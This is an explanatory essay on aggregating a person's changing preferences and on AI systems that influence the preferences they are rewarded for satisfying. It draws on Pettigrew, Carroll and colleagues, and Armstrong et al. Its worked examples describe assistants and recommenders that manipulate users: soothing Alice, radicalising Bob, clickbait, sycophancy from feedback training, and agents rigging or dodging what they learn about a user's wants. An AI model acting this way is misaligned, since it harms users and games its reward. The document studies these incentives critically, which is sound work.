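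Pettigrew takes an average because he thinks a compromise shouldn't be further from anyone's view than it has to be. Suppose a designer put Alice's overall preference for salad at 7, when her preferences on the three days are 6, −8 and 5 (negative numbers favour the burger). A value of 6 would be closer to all three. Pettigrew proves that, even with many options, the weighted averages are exactly the compromises that can't be moved closer to everyone at once. The proof measures distance in the ordinary geometric way, which he defends with five further conditions. It's a good argument for averaging, but it doesn't help choose Alice's dinner, because every number from −8 to 6 is a weighted average of her three preferences.

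Equal weights turn salad's three-day lead of 3 into an average lead of 1.

If Tuesday has a weight of ½ and the other days ¼ each, the burger wins:

> ¼ · 6 − ½ · 8 + ¼ · 5 = −1.25

If Monday and Wednesday share the remaining weight equally, the burger wins whenever Tuesday's weight is above 11/27, or about 41%.

Even with equal weights, the result depends on which selves the designer includes. If Alice had preferred salad by 6 on each of the 29 days before her craving, and the designer weighted those days and Tuesday equally, salad would win by about 5.5.

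### Who sets the weights

Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves almost entirely open how much weight a person should give to her different selves, although some choices are more reasonable than others. Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* describes his two main suggestions. A person should give more weight to selves who are psychologically closer to her present self, for example because they share more of her memories and values. She should also give some weight to a past self if she now justly benefits from that self's sacrifices.

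Neither suggestion helps much in Alice's case. Her Monday and Tuesday selves are a day apart and share nearly all their memories, so closeness hardly distinguishes them, though on Tuesday it may favour the self with the craving. The second suggestion might give her Monday preference more weight if she had gone hungry that day to make her diet work, but it doesn't specify how much more.

Burri makes a similar complaint about the theory as a whole. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to sign now, but he knows that when he retires he would rather spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's formula can support either choice, depending on the weights. If selves psychologically closer to his present self get more weight, Fernando should sign. But Burri also imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will want to give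 to charity when she retires. By the same reasoning, she should commit her money to the portraits. Burri thinks it is at least reasonable to give her retired self more weight because its values are morally better.

Pettigrew could accept this, since he doesn't claim to list everything that affects the weights. But then the moral judgement decides what Fernanda should do, and the formula only records it. Burri grants that the formula is still useful as a check, because if no weights could justify a decision, something has probably gone wrong. For example, if all three of Alice's selves preferred soup to a sandwich, no set of weights could justify the sandwich. Burri still recommends the book, because she doubts that any work in decision theory could give much more practical guidance.

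Pettigrew also acknowledges that the formula can rank two options differently depending on how finely someone describes the outcomes, particularly when the person choosing doesn't know how her values will develop. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail that no further fact would matter to any of her selves. If Alice might later care where her meat comes from, her assistant would need to specify the meat's source when comparing a burger with a salad.

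### Following the present preference

The simplest rule gives all the weight to what the person wants now. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, uses social media to illustrate the rule's main problem. At 1pm he wants to log on for five minutes. His second choice is not to log on, and his last is to stay on for half an hour. But he knows that once he has logged on, he will want to stay for half an hour, and afterwards he will wish he hadn't. If he does what he prefers at each moment, he stays on for half an hour, which is the outcome he ranks last both before logging on and afterwards.

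He can avoid this by predicting his own behaviour and not logging on, which gets him his second choice. He can also install an app that cuts him off after five minutes, which gets him his first choice minus the cost of the app. Or he can make a plan and stick to it even after his preferences change. Pettigrew objects that a person who always did this would be bound for life by the first plan she made that covered everything.

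Alice uses her assistant like the app when she asks it on Monday to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant follows only her present preferences, it will accept the instruction on Monday and drop it on Tuesday. She then gets salad if the restaurant requires a firm order on Monday, and the burger otherwise. Her dinner shouldn't seem to depend on the restaurant's ordering deadline, but the rule lets her change her mind, and any other rule needs a justification for overruling her.

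### Preferences about what to prefer

One way to settle the conflict might be to ask Alice which of her preferences she would prefer to have. Voorhoeve examines this idea in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*. He seeks a public standard of welfare for questions of justice, and he considers only informed preferences. He calls all of a person's tastes and values her preference type. Her *limited* preferences compare situations with her type held fixed, while her *extended* preferences compare combinations of situation and type, such as being a poor artist who loves art and being a rich banker who loves banking.

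Paul is a struggling artist. On a scale from 0 for the worst combination of life and values to 1 for the best, he rates his present life 0.8. He rates life as a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3, because he doesn't want to become someone who cares nothing for art. But if he became that banker, he would rate his new life 1.

If we judge each life by the values Paul would have in it, as Bykvist does, banking scores 1 and art 0.8. Helping Paul become a banker would then benefit him more than helping him remain an artist, but this leaves out how much he now wants to stay as he is. If we judge both lives by his present values, art scores 0.8 and banking 0.3. However, if he became a contented banker, we would have to tell him that he was badly off by standards he no longer held.

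Voorhoeve also rejects an average weighted by how long Paul holds each set of values. Suppose Paul spends 30 years as an artist and then 10 as a banker. The banker's life scores ¾ · 0.3 + ¼ · 1 = 0.475, while the artist's life scores at least ¾ · 0.8 = 0.6, even if the banker thinks it worthless. This average could therefore count evening classes that revived his love of art as good for him, even though he now sees no point in them.

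A change in limited preferences alone causes no such trouble. Voorhoeve describes a woman who cares only about pleasure and books a fish restaurant for her birthday, but no longer likes fish by then. She always thought the best dinner was the one she would enjoy most, so a steak house is better for her. Alice's change could be like this. If she thinks every day that she should eat whatever she will most enjoy, the burger is better for her. But if on Monday she wants to be someone who sticks to her plans, and on Tuesday she finds that ideal ridiculous, her extended preferences have changed too. Pettigrew makes the same point about choosing whether to have children, since a new parent may come to love parenthood and also be glad that he does.

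Voorhoeve concludes that we should measure welfare with a list of things that people with different values can recognise as important, such as health, friendship and the ability to develop the tastes one wants to have. The usual objection is that such a list ignores each person's own view of her good. He replies that no preference-based measure can fully respect that view if it changes. This weakens the objection but doesn't determine how much a healthy dinner is worth compared with an enjoyable one.

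### One vote for each self

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, propose a rule that doesn't need anyone to choose weights. Like the proposal that Pettigrew rejects, it scores options from 0 to 1 for every self, but here 0 is the self's worst option on the menu and 1 is its best. It then adds up the scores. They derive the rule from several conditions, including that the ranking must be consistent, follow the selves when they all agree, and treat them alike.

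Peitler and Schlag apply the rule to a standard economic model of impatience, in which each day's self gives full weight to spending on that day and less to spending later. Economists often measure such a person's welfare by her long-run utility, which removes the extra impatience. Peitler and Schlag object that this measure can ignore a later self's preference. Suppose the second day's self prefers one of two spending plans, and every other self, including the first day's, is indifferent. The plan that self prefers ought to count as better, but both plans can have the same long-run utility.

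Here is a simple case with their rule. Someone has £100 to spend over two days, and every pound is worth the same to her on the day she spends it. On the first day, she values second-day spending at half that rate. On the second, she cares only about that day. Each self's best plan is worth 100 to her, so dividing by 100 puts both on the same range, and the total is:

> [first-day spending + 1.5 × second-day spending] / 100

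The rule favours saving everything for the second day, because both selves benefit from second-day spending and only one benefits from first-day spending. If each extra pound were worth less than the last, the rule would recommend spending that rises over time. Both results assume that later selves don't care about the past, and Peitler and Schlag leave open whether that is plausible.

On Wednesday, Alice cares what she ate on Tuesday. If the menu has only salad and a burger, each day's self gives 1 to one meal and 0 to the other, so salad wins by two votes to one. Salad would still win if her craving for the burger were a hundred times stronger. If we assumed that she didn't care about the past, we would drop Wednesday's vote and the result would be a tie.

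The menu also affects the margin, because adding an option that nobody would choose can make the strength of Alice's preferences matter. Suppose no dinner is a third option. On the earlier scale from 0 to 10, Alice gives salad 10 and the burger 4 on Monday, and salad 2 and the burger 10 on Tuesday. We add a Wednesday on which she gives salad 10 and the burger 5. Salad then scores 1 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.2 and the burger scores 0.4 + 1 + 0.5 = 1.9, so salad's lead falls from 1 to 0.3.

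### Multiplying instead of adding

A sum can favour an option that is very bad for one self if it is good enough for the others. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, suggest a way to prevent this when an AI system serves several people. Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. After every ten dinners, it counts how often each friend has been to her preferred kind of restaurant so far. The score is the product of all these counts, which treats each friend at each count as a separate person. Economists call such a product Nash welfare.

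Suppose two friends have 20 dinners together, with checkpoints after 10 and 20, and each gets her preferred kind of dinner 10 times in total. If one friend gets her preferred kind at all of the first 10, the score is 10 · 0 · 10 · 10 = 0. If they split the first 10 equally, it is 5 · 5 · 10 · 10 = 2,500. Adding the counts instead of multiplying them gives 30 in both cases.

The friends' tastes stay the same in this example, and only their satisfaction changes. But a designer could use the same calculation for someone whose preferences change. Suppose Alice's assistant can also order a salad with a burger patty on top, which she would rate at 7 on every day:

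| Meal | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 10 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 200 |
| Burger | 4 | 10 | 5 | 19 | 200 |
| Salad with a patty | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 343 |

Plain salad has the highest sum, but it leaves Alice with only 2 on Tuesday. The compromise has by far the highest product. The burger and the salad have equal products, although the salad's sum is higher by 3.

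Another advantage of a product is that the days don't need to share a unit. If we double all of Tuesday's numbers, every product doubles and the order stays the same. But the ranking now depends on which outcome counts as zero, which in the table is no dinner at all. If we added 100 to every number, plain salad would score 110 · 102 · 110 = 1,234,200 and the compromise 107³ = 1,225,043, so plain salad would win. A single zero also makes the whole score zero, however well the other selves do, and two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

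Risk causes another problem. Suppose a coin toss would give 10 to one of a person's two selves and nothing to the other, while a safe option would give each 4. Both selves prefer the toss because it gives each an expected 5. But the product of the two amounts is always 0 after the toss and 16 under the safe option, so a system that maximised the expected product would choose the option both selves like less. It could multiply the expected values instead and get 25 for the toss, but then it would rate the toss above both of its possible results. Peitler and Schlag reject the bargaining rule that maximises such a product because it can't be expressed as a single consistent preference over gambles. Someone who cares more about protecting each self than about this kind of consistency may still use the rule.

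### What a system would have to know

The rules also differ in how much information they need, and each leaves at least one decision to the designer.

| Rule | What the system needs to know | What the designer has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Present preferences only | What the person wants now | Whether she can bind her later selves |
| Bykvist | How she would feel about each whole life while leading it | What to do if her attitude changes during a life |
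| Pettigrew | Her present beliefs, and her utilities at every time on one scale | The weights |
| Extended preferences | Which preferences she would want to have, before and after a change | Whether the earlier or the later answer counts |
| Peitler and Schlag | How each self rates everything on the menu, relative to its best and worst options | What is on the menu |
| Nash welfare | How far each self is above a meaningful zero | Where the zero is, and which moments count as separate selves |

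Only the first rule relies entirely on preferences that the system could ask about at the time. On Tuesday, the assistant can ask Alice about her craving and look up what she said on Monday, but it has to predict the regret she will feel on Wednesday, which it could do fairly well if she has broken her diet before.

Aneri has never been a police officer, so a system can't learn from an earlier time when she did the job. It could look at how other recruits' values changed, which is how Aneri knows that her own would probably shift towards conformity. That might show how much the average recruit comes to like the work, but not whether Aneri's utility would rise to 10 or only to 6. If her present and future selves count equally, she should join if it would rise to 10, since (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, which is more than 5. She should not join if it would rise only to 6, since (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5. The prediction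 also depends on the system's own advice, because if the system persuades her to join, it helps bring about the self whose preferences it is trying to predict.

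## What happens when the system can change the preferences it is meant to satisfy?

So far, nothing the assistant did has changed how Alice feels about Tuesday's dinner. Suppose it can also talk to her about food. It orders the burger on Tuesday and spends the evening soothing her worries about her health. On Wednesday, she is glad she ate the burger, with strength 4, instead of wishing she had eaten salad, with strength 5. The three-day sum for salad was 6 − 8 + 5 = 3. Now it is 6 − 8 − 4 = −6, which favors the burger by 6.

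The assistant has also raised its own score. Under Heathwood's rule, each day's preference adds or subtracts half its margin, depending on the meal. Without soothing Alice, the assistant's best choice was salad, which scored 3 − 4 + 2.5 = 1.5. If it orders the burger and soothes her, it scores −3 + 4 + 2 = 3. The menu hasn't changed, so the extra 1.5 comes entirely from changing Alice.

Later in Carroll and colleagues' story about Alice, her assistant, which engineers trained to maximise her future satisfaction, has learned that calming her fears works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly, without guilt and truly satisfied, but this outcome might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

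### A model in which preferences can change

The Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process that Carroll and colleagues proposed has five parts:

- a set of situations, such as what is on Alice's plate
- a set of cognitive states, such as worried Alice and soothed Alice
- a set of actions the system can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next situation and next cognitive state, given the present ones and the action
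- a reward function for each cognitive state, which can evaluate any step, including steps that happen while the person is in a different state

Because of the last part, worried Alice can have preferences about what soothed Alice eats. The transition rule captures the system's influence on Alice. A system that learns which actions lead to high reward also learns, at least implicitly, how those actions affect her. The training algorithm treats a change in Alice the same way as a change in the restaurant's menu.

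Sometimes a person's reward functions give different numbers but agree on the best policy, and a designer can choose that policy. Carroll and colleagues call a case *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach.

To say that a system changed someone, we also need to know what would have happened without it. The model assumes an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing, and compares how the person's cognitive states develop under that policy and under others. An objective creates an influence incentive if and only if every best policy for it makes those states develop differently than they would under inaction.

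This definition includes side effects. If every optimal policy includes an action that changes the person, the objective creates an influence incentive, even if training rewards that action for an unrelated reason. The definition also covers good influence, such as a tutor getting a pupil interested in chemistry. It's not always clear what counts as inaction, since a news feed, for example, has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary.

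They also assume that the designer knows all of a person's reward functions and how each action would change her. In practice, engineers would have to estimate both, perhaps from many people who pass through similar states. The problems below arise even with this knowledge, so better data wouldn't remove them.

### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original views. Bob evaluates the two actions as follows:

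| | Do nothing | Show conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the designer lets Bob's preferences at each step judge that step. This is the *real-time* objective. The first conspiracy theory costs 100, because original Bob is still the judge. Each later one earns 100, because by then Bob wants it. Over H steps, showing conspiracies every time earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing earns 10H:

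| Steps | Do nothing throughout | Show conspiracies throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 4 | 40 | 200 |

From the third step onwards, the system earns more reward by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Over three steps, the original Bob would score this policy at −300 and doing nothing at 30.

Even if original Bob had reported a number more negative than −100 to show how much he hated the idea, a system that planned far enough ahead would still get more reward by influencing him. If he reports −1,000, the system has to plan at least 13 steps ahead, since −1,000 + 12 × 100 = 200, which is more than 13 × 10 = 130. Original Bob could report a still more negative number to match the longer plan, but conspiracy-theorist Bob could then raise his own numbers. Carroll and colleagues point out that this escalation would never end.

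A defender of the real-time objective could say that Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist if the numbers are right, but only by assuming that the two Bobs' numbers are on the same scale. Another example shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Someone starts in a state where she values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence puts her in a state where she values inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Over three steps, inaction totals 5 + 5 + 5 = 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping totals 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences her, even though she prefers inaction by 5 in both states.

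Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect the person when all her temporal selves agree. Bykvist's view supports the opposite conclusion, because he judges each life by how much the person would favour it while leading it, and she gives everything a higher value after the influence. That argument has some force if the extra 20 represents a real gain in welfare. But a learner that only asked her to compare the two actions could not detect the 20, since her answers would show a margin of 5 in both states. An arbitrary choice of zero point could then give the system a reason to change her.

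The structure of Bob's case also doesn't show that influence is bad. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, so the real-time objective treats the two cases alike, although many people would want the system to encourage Diana and leave Bob alone.

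### Whose preferences should judge?

Designers often choose, without realising it, which of a person's preferences to use in evaluating outcomes. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning typically treat engagement, such as a click, as reward. A user clicks because of what she wants at that moment, so these systems come close to the real-time objective. Engineers who learn someone's reward function once, at the start, and then train a system on it are closer to an *initial* objective, which evaluates everything that follows by her first preferences. A *final* objective evaluates everything by her last preferences, including what happened before she had them.

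For Alice's dinner, these objectives correspond to counting only Tuesday, only Monday or only Wednesday. Here are the assistant's best order and its score, with and without the soothing:

| Whose preferences count | Without soothing | With soothing |
|---|---|---|
| All three days equally | Salad, 1.5 | Burger, 3 |
| Tuesday only (real-time) | Burger, 4 | Burger, 4 |
| Monday only (initial) | Salad, 3 | Salad, 3 |
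| Wednesday only (final) | Salad, 2.5 | Burger, 2 |

Soothing raises the assistant's score only when all three days count, but other kinds of influence would raise it under some of the other rules. If only Tuesday counts, the assistant could send Alice photographs of burgers before dinner. Raising her craving from 8 to 12 would raise its score from 4 to 6. If only Wednesday counts, it could order salad and then frighten her about burgers until she preferred having eaten salad by 20, which would give it a score of 10. Pettigrew's weighted average has the same weakness, because the assistant can gain by changing any later self with a positive weight if the change is easy and large enough.

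The initial objective, which scores the meal only by what Alice wants on Monday, is unsafe even though nothing the assistant does to her afterwards affects the score.

### Holding someone to her first preferences

A system that serves someone's initial preferences may stop her from developing new ones. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when engineers learn his reward function, the best policy under that function is to keep showing him conspiracies. If he recovers, the system draws him back in, because it still evaluates outcomes by his original preferences. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on the initial views of a patient who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought could encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them.

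Engineers who relearn the reward function every month will get the same one each time if the system keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist, because he will keep asking for conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues also imagine how lock-in could arise in a cooking game where a person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and doing either job makes the person like it more. Suppose he cares only about plates at first. A robot that serves his initial preferences has a reason to stop him from picking up an onion, because he might come to like the job. Under the real-time objective, the robot has a reason to stop him from picking up plates instead, because if he learns to prefer onions, he can enjoy three deliveries per soup rather than one.

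Acting on a person's initial preferences can lead them to abandon those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of a would-be poet whose ambition fades as he grows older. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it. The initial objective rewards the assistant for making Derek a poet and keeping him one, because he originally wanted that, even though he now rates his life −10 at every step.

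This is an influence incentive, even though the assistant gets no reward for Derek's change of heart itself, which comes with the life his earlier self valued. Some philosophers would still say the poetry is good for Derek, since they hold that a person can benefit from getting what he once wanted. But the initial objective puts no limit on the harm to the later Derek. A system with that objective would behave the same way even if he rated each day at −1,000.

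In another of the paper's examples, the system can satisfy a man's original preferences only by changing them. He drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one less than he aims for, so to get him to drink two, the system has to make him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. His score rises from −1 to 0 by his original preferences, but drinking two units scores −5 by his new ones, because he has missed his target and now worries about it.

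### Letting the last preferences judge everything

People often understand their lives better in retrospect, which is the usual argument for the final objective, but that is a poor reason to let a system shape the preferences it is judged by. Under this objective, influencing Bob scores higher than leaving him alone, even in a single step. If the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he ends the step as a conspiracy theorist and scores the result at 100. If it does nothing, he stays as he was and scores the result at 10. Original Bob's objection, which delayed the benefit under the real-time objective, no longer counts.

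Carroll and colleagues suggest that ordinary training from human feedback resembles this objective. An annotator rates a chatbot's answer after reading all of it, so she rates it in whatever state it has left her. Training will reinforce flattery, a confident tone or a convenient omission if it makes her think better of the answer. The comparison treats every word as a separate step and assumes that each annotator starts each answer in the same state. Carroll and colleagues accept that this stretches the idea of preference change. If a step is a whole answer instead, the same procedure looks like one-step planning.

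### Planning further ahead

Bob's case suggests that long-term planning makes influence more attractive. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simplified class of cases under the real-time objective. Their Theorem 1 assumes that:

- there are finitely many situations and actions, and every action has a certain result
- the person has two possible cognitive states, and she starts in the first
- one particular action, in a situation the system can reach, moves her to the second
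- she can never go back

If a system can earn a higher long-run average reward per step after changing a person's preferences than it ever could without changing them, then every optimal policy changes them when the planning horizon is long enough.

This is because changing her causes a one-time loss, while the benefit keeps accumulating. If the system loses 5,000 by changing her and then gains an extra 2 per step, it makes up the loss after 2,500 steps. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he returns to his original views when the system stops. The result is the same for him only because the system can keep showing him conspiracies.

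The theorem concerns undiscounted sums of reward. If engineers discount later rewards, a large enough initial loss can outweigh even an endless stream of benefits. But the discounting may have to be severe. With Bob's numbers and no end date, influencing him still yields a higher discounted total if each step counts for more than 55% of the one before. The theorem also doesn't apply if the changed person is harder to please, but a system that can change people in many ways needs to find only one that makes them easier to please.

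Engineers might respond by making systems plan only a short way ahead. This has three separate effects.

A system that plans fewer steps can carry out fewer kinds of influence. If teaching someone a difficult idea or wearing down her resistance takes 20 steps, a system that trains on 10-step episodes can't learn to do either. Even when influence is possible, it may not increase total reward within a short plan, as with Bob before the third step. But a short plan also leaves out the long-term losses from influence, so some harmful influence increases total reward only when the system plans few steps ahead.

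Clickbait is the standard example of hidden harm. A misleading headline gets more clicks now but leaves the reader disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Suppose an honest headline earns 5 and clickbait earns 8, but after clickbait the next headline earns only 1. A system that plans only one step ahead always chooses clickbait. Over two steps, clickbait followed by anything earns 8 + 1 = 9, while an honest headline followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13. If the system makes a new two-step plan before every headline, it keeps choosing the honest one and putting off the clickbait.

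So one-step planning, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic, doesn't reliably prevent influence, and neither does any other planning length. In one of their examples, influencing someone gives a reward of -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while inaction gives 1 at every step. Influence gives a higher total reward than inaction if the system plans between 6 and 15 steps ahead, but not if it plans fewer or more. A real system can influence people in many ways, each favored by a different range of planning lengths, so planning further ahead could remove the incentive to show clickbait but create one to form addictive habits in users.

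A system may also plan further ahead than its engineers think. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube's recommender in 2016 chose each video to maximise how long the user would watch during the whole session. Such a system appears to plan only one step ahead because it scores only the next video, but the watch time it predicts depends on the videos it will recommend later. Engineers deploy the system, record how long people watch, retrain the predictor on those records and deploy it again. Each round improves the choice of the next video, given how the current system will continue. If the predictions are accurate enough and the audience is stable, repeated rounds lead to the same policy as planning for the entire session. Real audiences aren't that stable, so the result describes a tendency rather than what YouTube's system actually did.

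### Steering what the system learns

In Bob's case, the system already knows his reward functions. A system that is still learning what someone wants can also gain by influencing what it learns, sometimes without changing the person. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this with the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Becoming a banker is easy and earns a reward of 10, while becoming a doctor is hard and earns 1. The child can ask only one parent.

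If the child knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor", she can choose her own goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this *riggable*. A process is unriggable if the learner's expected reward function, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever policy the learner follows. For example, if each parent is equally likely to give either answer, the child expects an even mixture of the two goals whichever parent she asks.

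A stronger requirement is that the process be *uninfluenceable*, meaning that facts outside the learner's control determine the correct reward function and the learner's actions only help it discover those facts. The child's process meets this requirement if she knows that her parents agree on a career but not which one. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but the reverse doesn't always hold. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns its reward by winning. Before the toss, it can swap the goals so that it earns its reward by losing instead. The chance that its goal will be a win for white stays at one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent still swaps because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

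A riggable process can also make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. Asking the father is then better under both the banker's reward function and the doctor's. But the child still asks her mother, because she can then expect a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for any riggable process, some relabeling of its reward functions produces this kind of sacrifice.

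The researchers also trained agents by trial and error on a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father next to the starting square and the mother further away. Each move reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked neither parent gave each career a probability of one half. They counted the mother's answer as correct.

| What the agent knew | What it learned to do | Score by its own reckoning | True score | Score available |
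|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Visit the mother, then get the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Ask the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, the agent wastes moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because the banker's goal counts fully only after the agent hears the answer. In the middle row, it avoids asking a question because the answer would lower its score.

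Suppose Alice's assistant learns her preference by asking once. It can ask on Monday, when she wants salad, or wait until Tuesday, when she is hungry and wants a burger. If she prefers the burger by 8 on Tuesday but salad by only 6 on Monday, and the assistant earns more for satisfying the stronger preference, it has a reason to wait. By waiting, it chooses which day's preference to learn without changing what she wants on either day.

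Uninfluenceable learning would remove that choice, though it wouldn't protect Derek. No later action can alter what he wanted on the first day, so a system that serves that preference can't rig what it learns, but it still turns him into an unhappy poet. Uninfluenceable learning is also hard to combine with human correction. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. If Alice can correct her assistant at any time, for example, the assistant can influence her corrections.

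### Evidence from trained systems

The grid experiments show that agents can learn rigging through ordinary training, without anyone programming it in, but these agents had only 36 possible states and no real person to influence. Evidence from recommenders and chatbots is closer to everyday use but harder to interpret.

YouTube tested having its recommender plan further ahead, partly to reduce clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the test succeeded. This supports their claim that how far ahead a system plans affects which kinds of influence are rewarded. In 2024, they considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders had also learned harmful forms of influence that take a long time to work.

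Neither sycophancy nor clickbait is clear evidence that a system has learned to make people easier to satisfy. Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is what we would expect if training rewards whatever makes people approve of an answer. But a chatbot can flatter someone successfully without changing her, if she already liked flattery. Clickbait also exploits a curiosity that readers already have, and the change it causes, a loss of trust, reduces the system's later reward.

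Randomised experiments by Shi and colleagues and by Kirk and colleagues showed that conversations with AI can affect what people say they would choose next time and how they feel when a conversation ends. But neither team trained a system on such changes, so their results don't show that reward produces this influence.

To test the second claim, researchers could train one chatbot on ratings of single answers and another on satisfaction over several months. At regular intervals, they could ask each chatbot's users, and a third group that used neither, the same questions about what they want. If only the chatbot trained on long-term satisfaction moved users towards wants it could satisfy more easily, that would be good evidence for the mechanism in Theorem 1.

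Many economists infer welfare from what people choose, so they also have reason to care about the result. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) argues that AI can become very good at satisfying wants it helped create, so people's choices aren't always independent evidence of their welfare. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it applies directly to reward learning. If a recommender has taught someone to want short videos, her clicks on them partly reflect the recommender's past behaviour.

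### Changed beliefs and changed preferences

The assistant could have soothed Alice in two ways. Suppose her Wednesday preference for salad, which has a strength of 5, is made up of 10 for health minus 5 for the burger's better taste. The 10 is there because she values her health at 100 and believes salad raises her chance of staying healthy by 10 percentage points.

If the assistant convinces her that the improvement is only 1 point, salad is worth 1 to her for health, and she prefers the burger by 5 − 1 = 4. If it instead leaves that belief alone but lowers the value she places on health from 100 to 10, salad is still worth 1 and she prefers the burger by the same amount. As with Miriam's vaccine, her rating would be the same either way.

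A designer who can separate Alice's basic wants from her beliefs about what each meal does can remove the reward for lying. The target would combine those wants with each meal's true effects. If salad really does improve Alice's chances by 10 points, convincing her otherwise wouldn't change the score, and salad would still be ahead by 5 on Wednesday. But making her care less about health would still put the burger ahead by 4. The assistant would also get no reward for correcting Alice if she was wrong all along, unless she wants to know the truth or needs it for some other choice.

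Carroll and colleagues agree that a change of belief shouldn't normally count as a change of reward function, but they doubt that anyone could fully separate beliefs from preferences. The assistant could at least ask Alice on Wednesday, "If the burger were as bad for you as you thought on Monday, would you still be glad you ate it?" If only her belief has changed, she should say no, since health would again be worth 10 to her and taste only 5. If she now cares less about health, she should say yes.

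The question works less well when a false belief has lasted a long time. Suppose the assistant at first changes only Alice's belief, by convincing her that burgers are harmless. Over the next year she gives up her diet and gradually stops thinking of herself as someone who looks after her health. When she learns the truth, her belief changes back, but she may no longer care enough about her health to want the salad.

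## Can the target be written so that changing the person earns nothing?

Once the assistant has soothed Alice, her three preferences together favour the burger by 6, because on Wednesday she is glad she ate it. A designer who doesn't want to reward the soothing could discard the Wednesday preference, since the assistant produced it. The other two preferences sum to 6 − 8 = −2, so the burger still wins by 2. Or the designer could replace the Wednesday preference with the one Alice would have had if the assistant had said nothing, which was for salad by 5. The sum is then 6 − 8 + 5 = 3, in favour of salad.

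The two repairs also give the assistant different incentives. With replacement, nothing it says to Alice can affect its score. With discarding, it gains nothing from the preference it creates, but it may gain by removing the one she would otherwise have had. Here it doesn't, because it scores 1.5 for ordering salad and leaving Alice alone, and only 1 for ordering the burger and soothing her. But if her craving on Tuesday had a strength of 10, ordering salad and leaving her alone would score (6 − 10 + 5)/2 = 0.5, and ordering the burger and soothing her would score (10 − 6)/2 = 2. The assistant would soothe her because her regret would have counted against the burger. This happens whenever the craving is stronger than 8.5.

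Replacement avoids this problem, but it depends on how Alice would have felt if the assistant hadn't soothed her, which nobody observed. Engineers could estimate this from similar people. Suppose that 80% of dieters whom nobody soothes regret their burger by 5, and the other 20% are glad of it by 4. The expected margin is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 4 = 3.2 in favour of salad, and salad wins the three-day sum by 1.2. It would win as long as more than two-thirds of such people regretted the burger. If Alice is one of those who would have been glad of it, the assistant will order her salad because of a regret she would never have felt.

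### Wants that earn no credit

The philosopher Christoph Fehige argued in 1998 that we do no good by creating a want and then satisfying it. In his view, called antifrustrationism, a satisfied preference is as good as no preference, other things being equal. In the formula for welfare, a satisfied want then contributes 0, while a frustrated one still contributes −s.

This removes the reward for some kinds of influence. When only Tuesday's preference counted, the assistant could raise its score by sending Alice photographs that made her crave the burger more. On Fehige's view, the burger scores 0 however much she craves it. But the assistant can still raise its score by soothing her. Suppose each frustrated preference subtracts its margin from the score. If the assistant leaves her alone, salad scores −8 and the burger scores −(6 + 5) = −11, so the best available score is −8. If it soothes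 her, the burger scores −6. The assistant has improved its score by removing a want that it was going to frustrate, and a user who wanted nothing at all would always give it the best possible score.

A defender can reply that people generally don't want others to talk them out of their wants, so removing a want this way frustrates another want. In this example, the reply works if Alice's wish not to be talked out of a want has a strength above 2.

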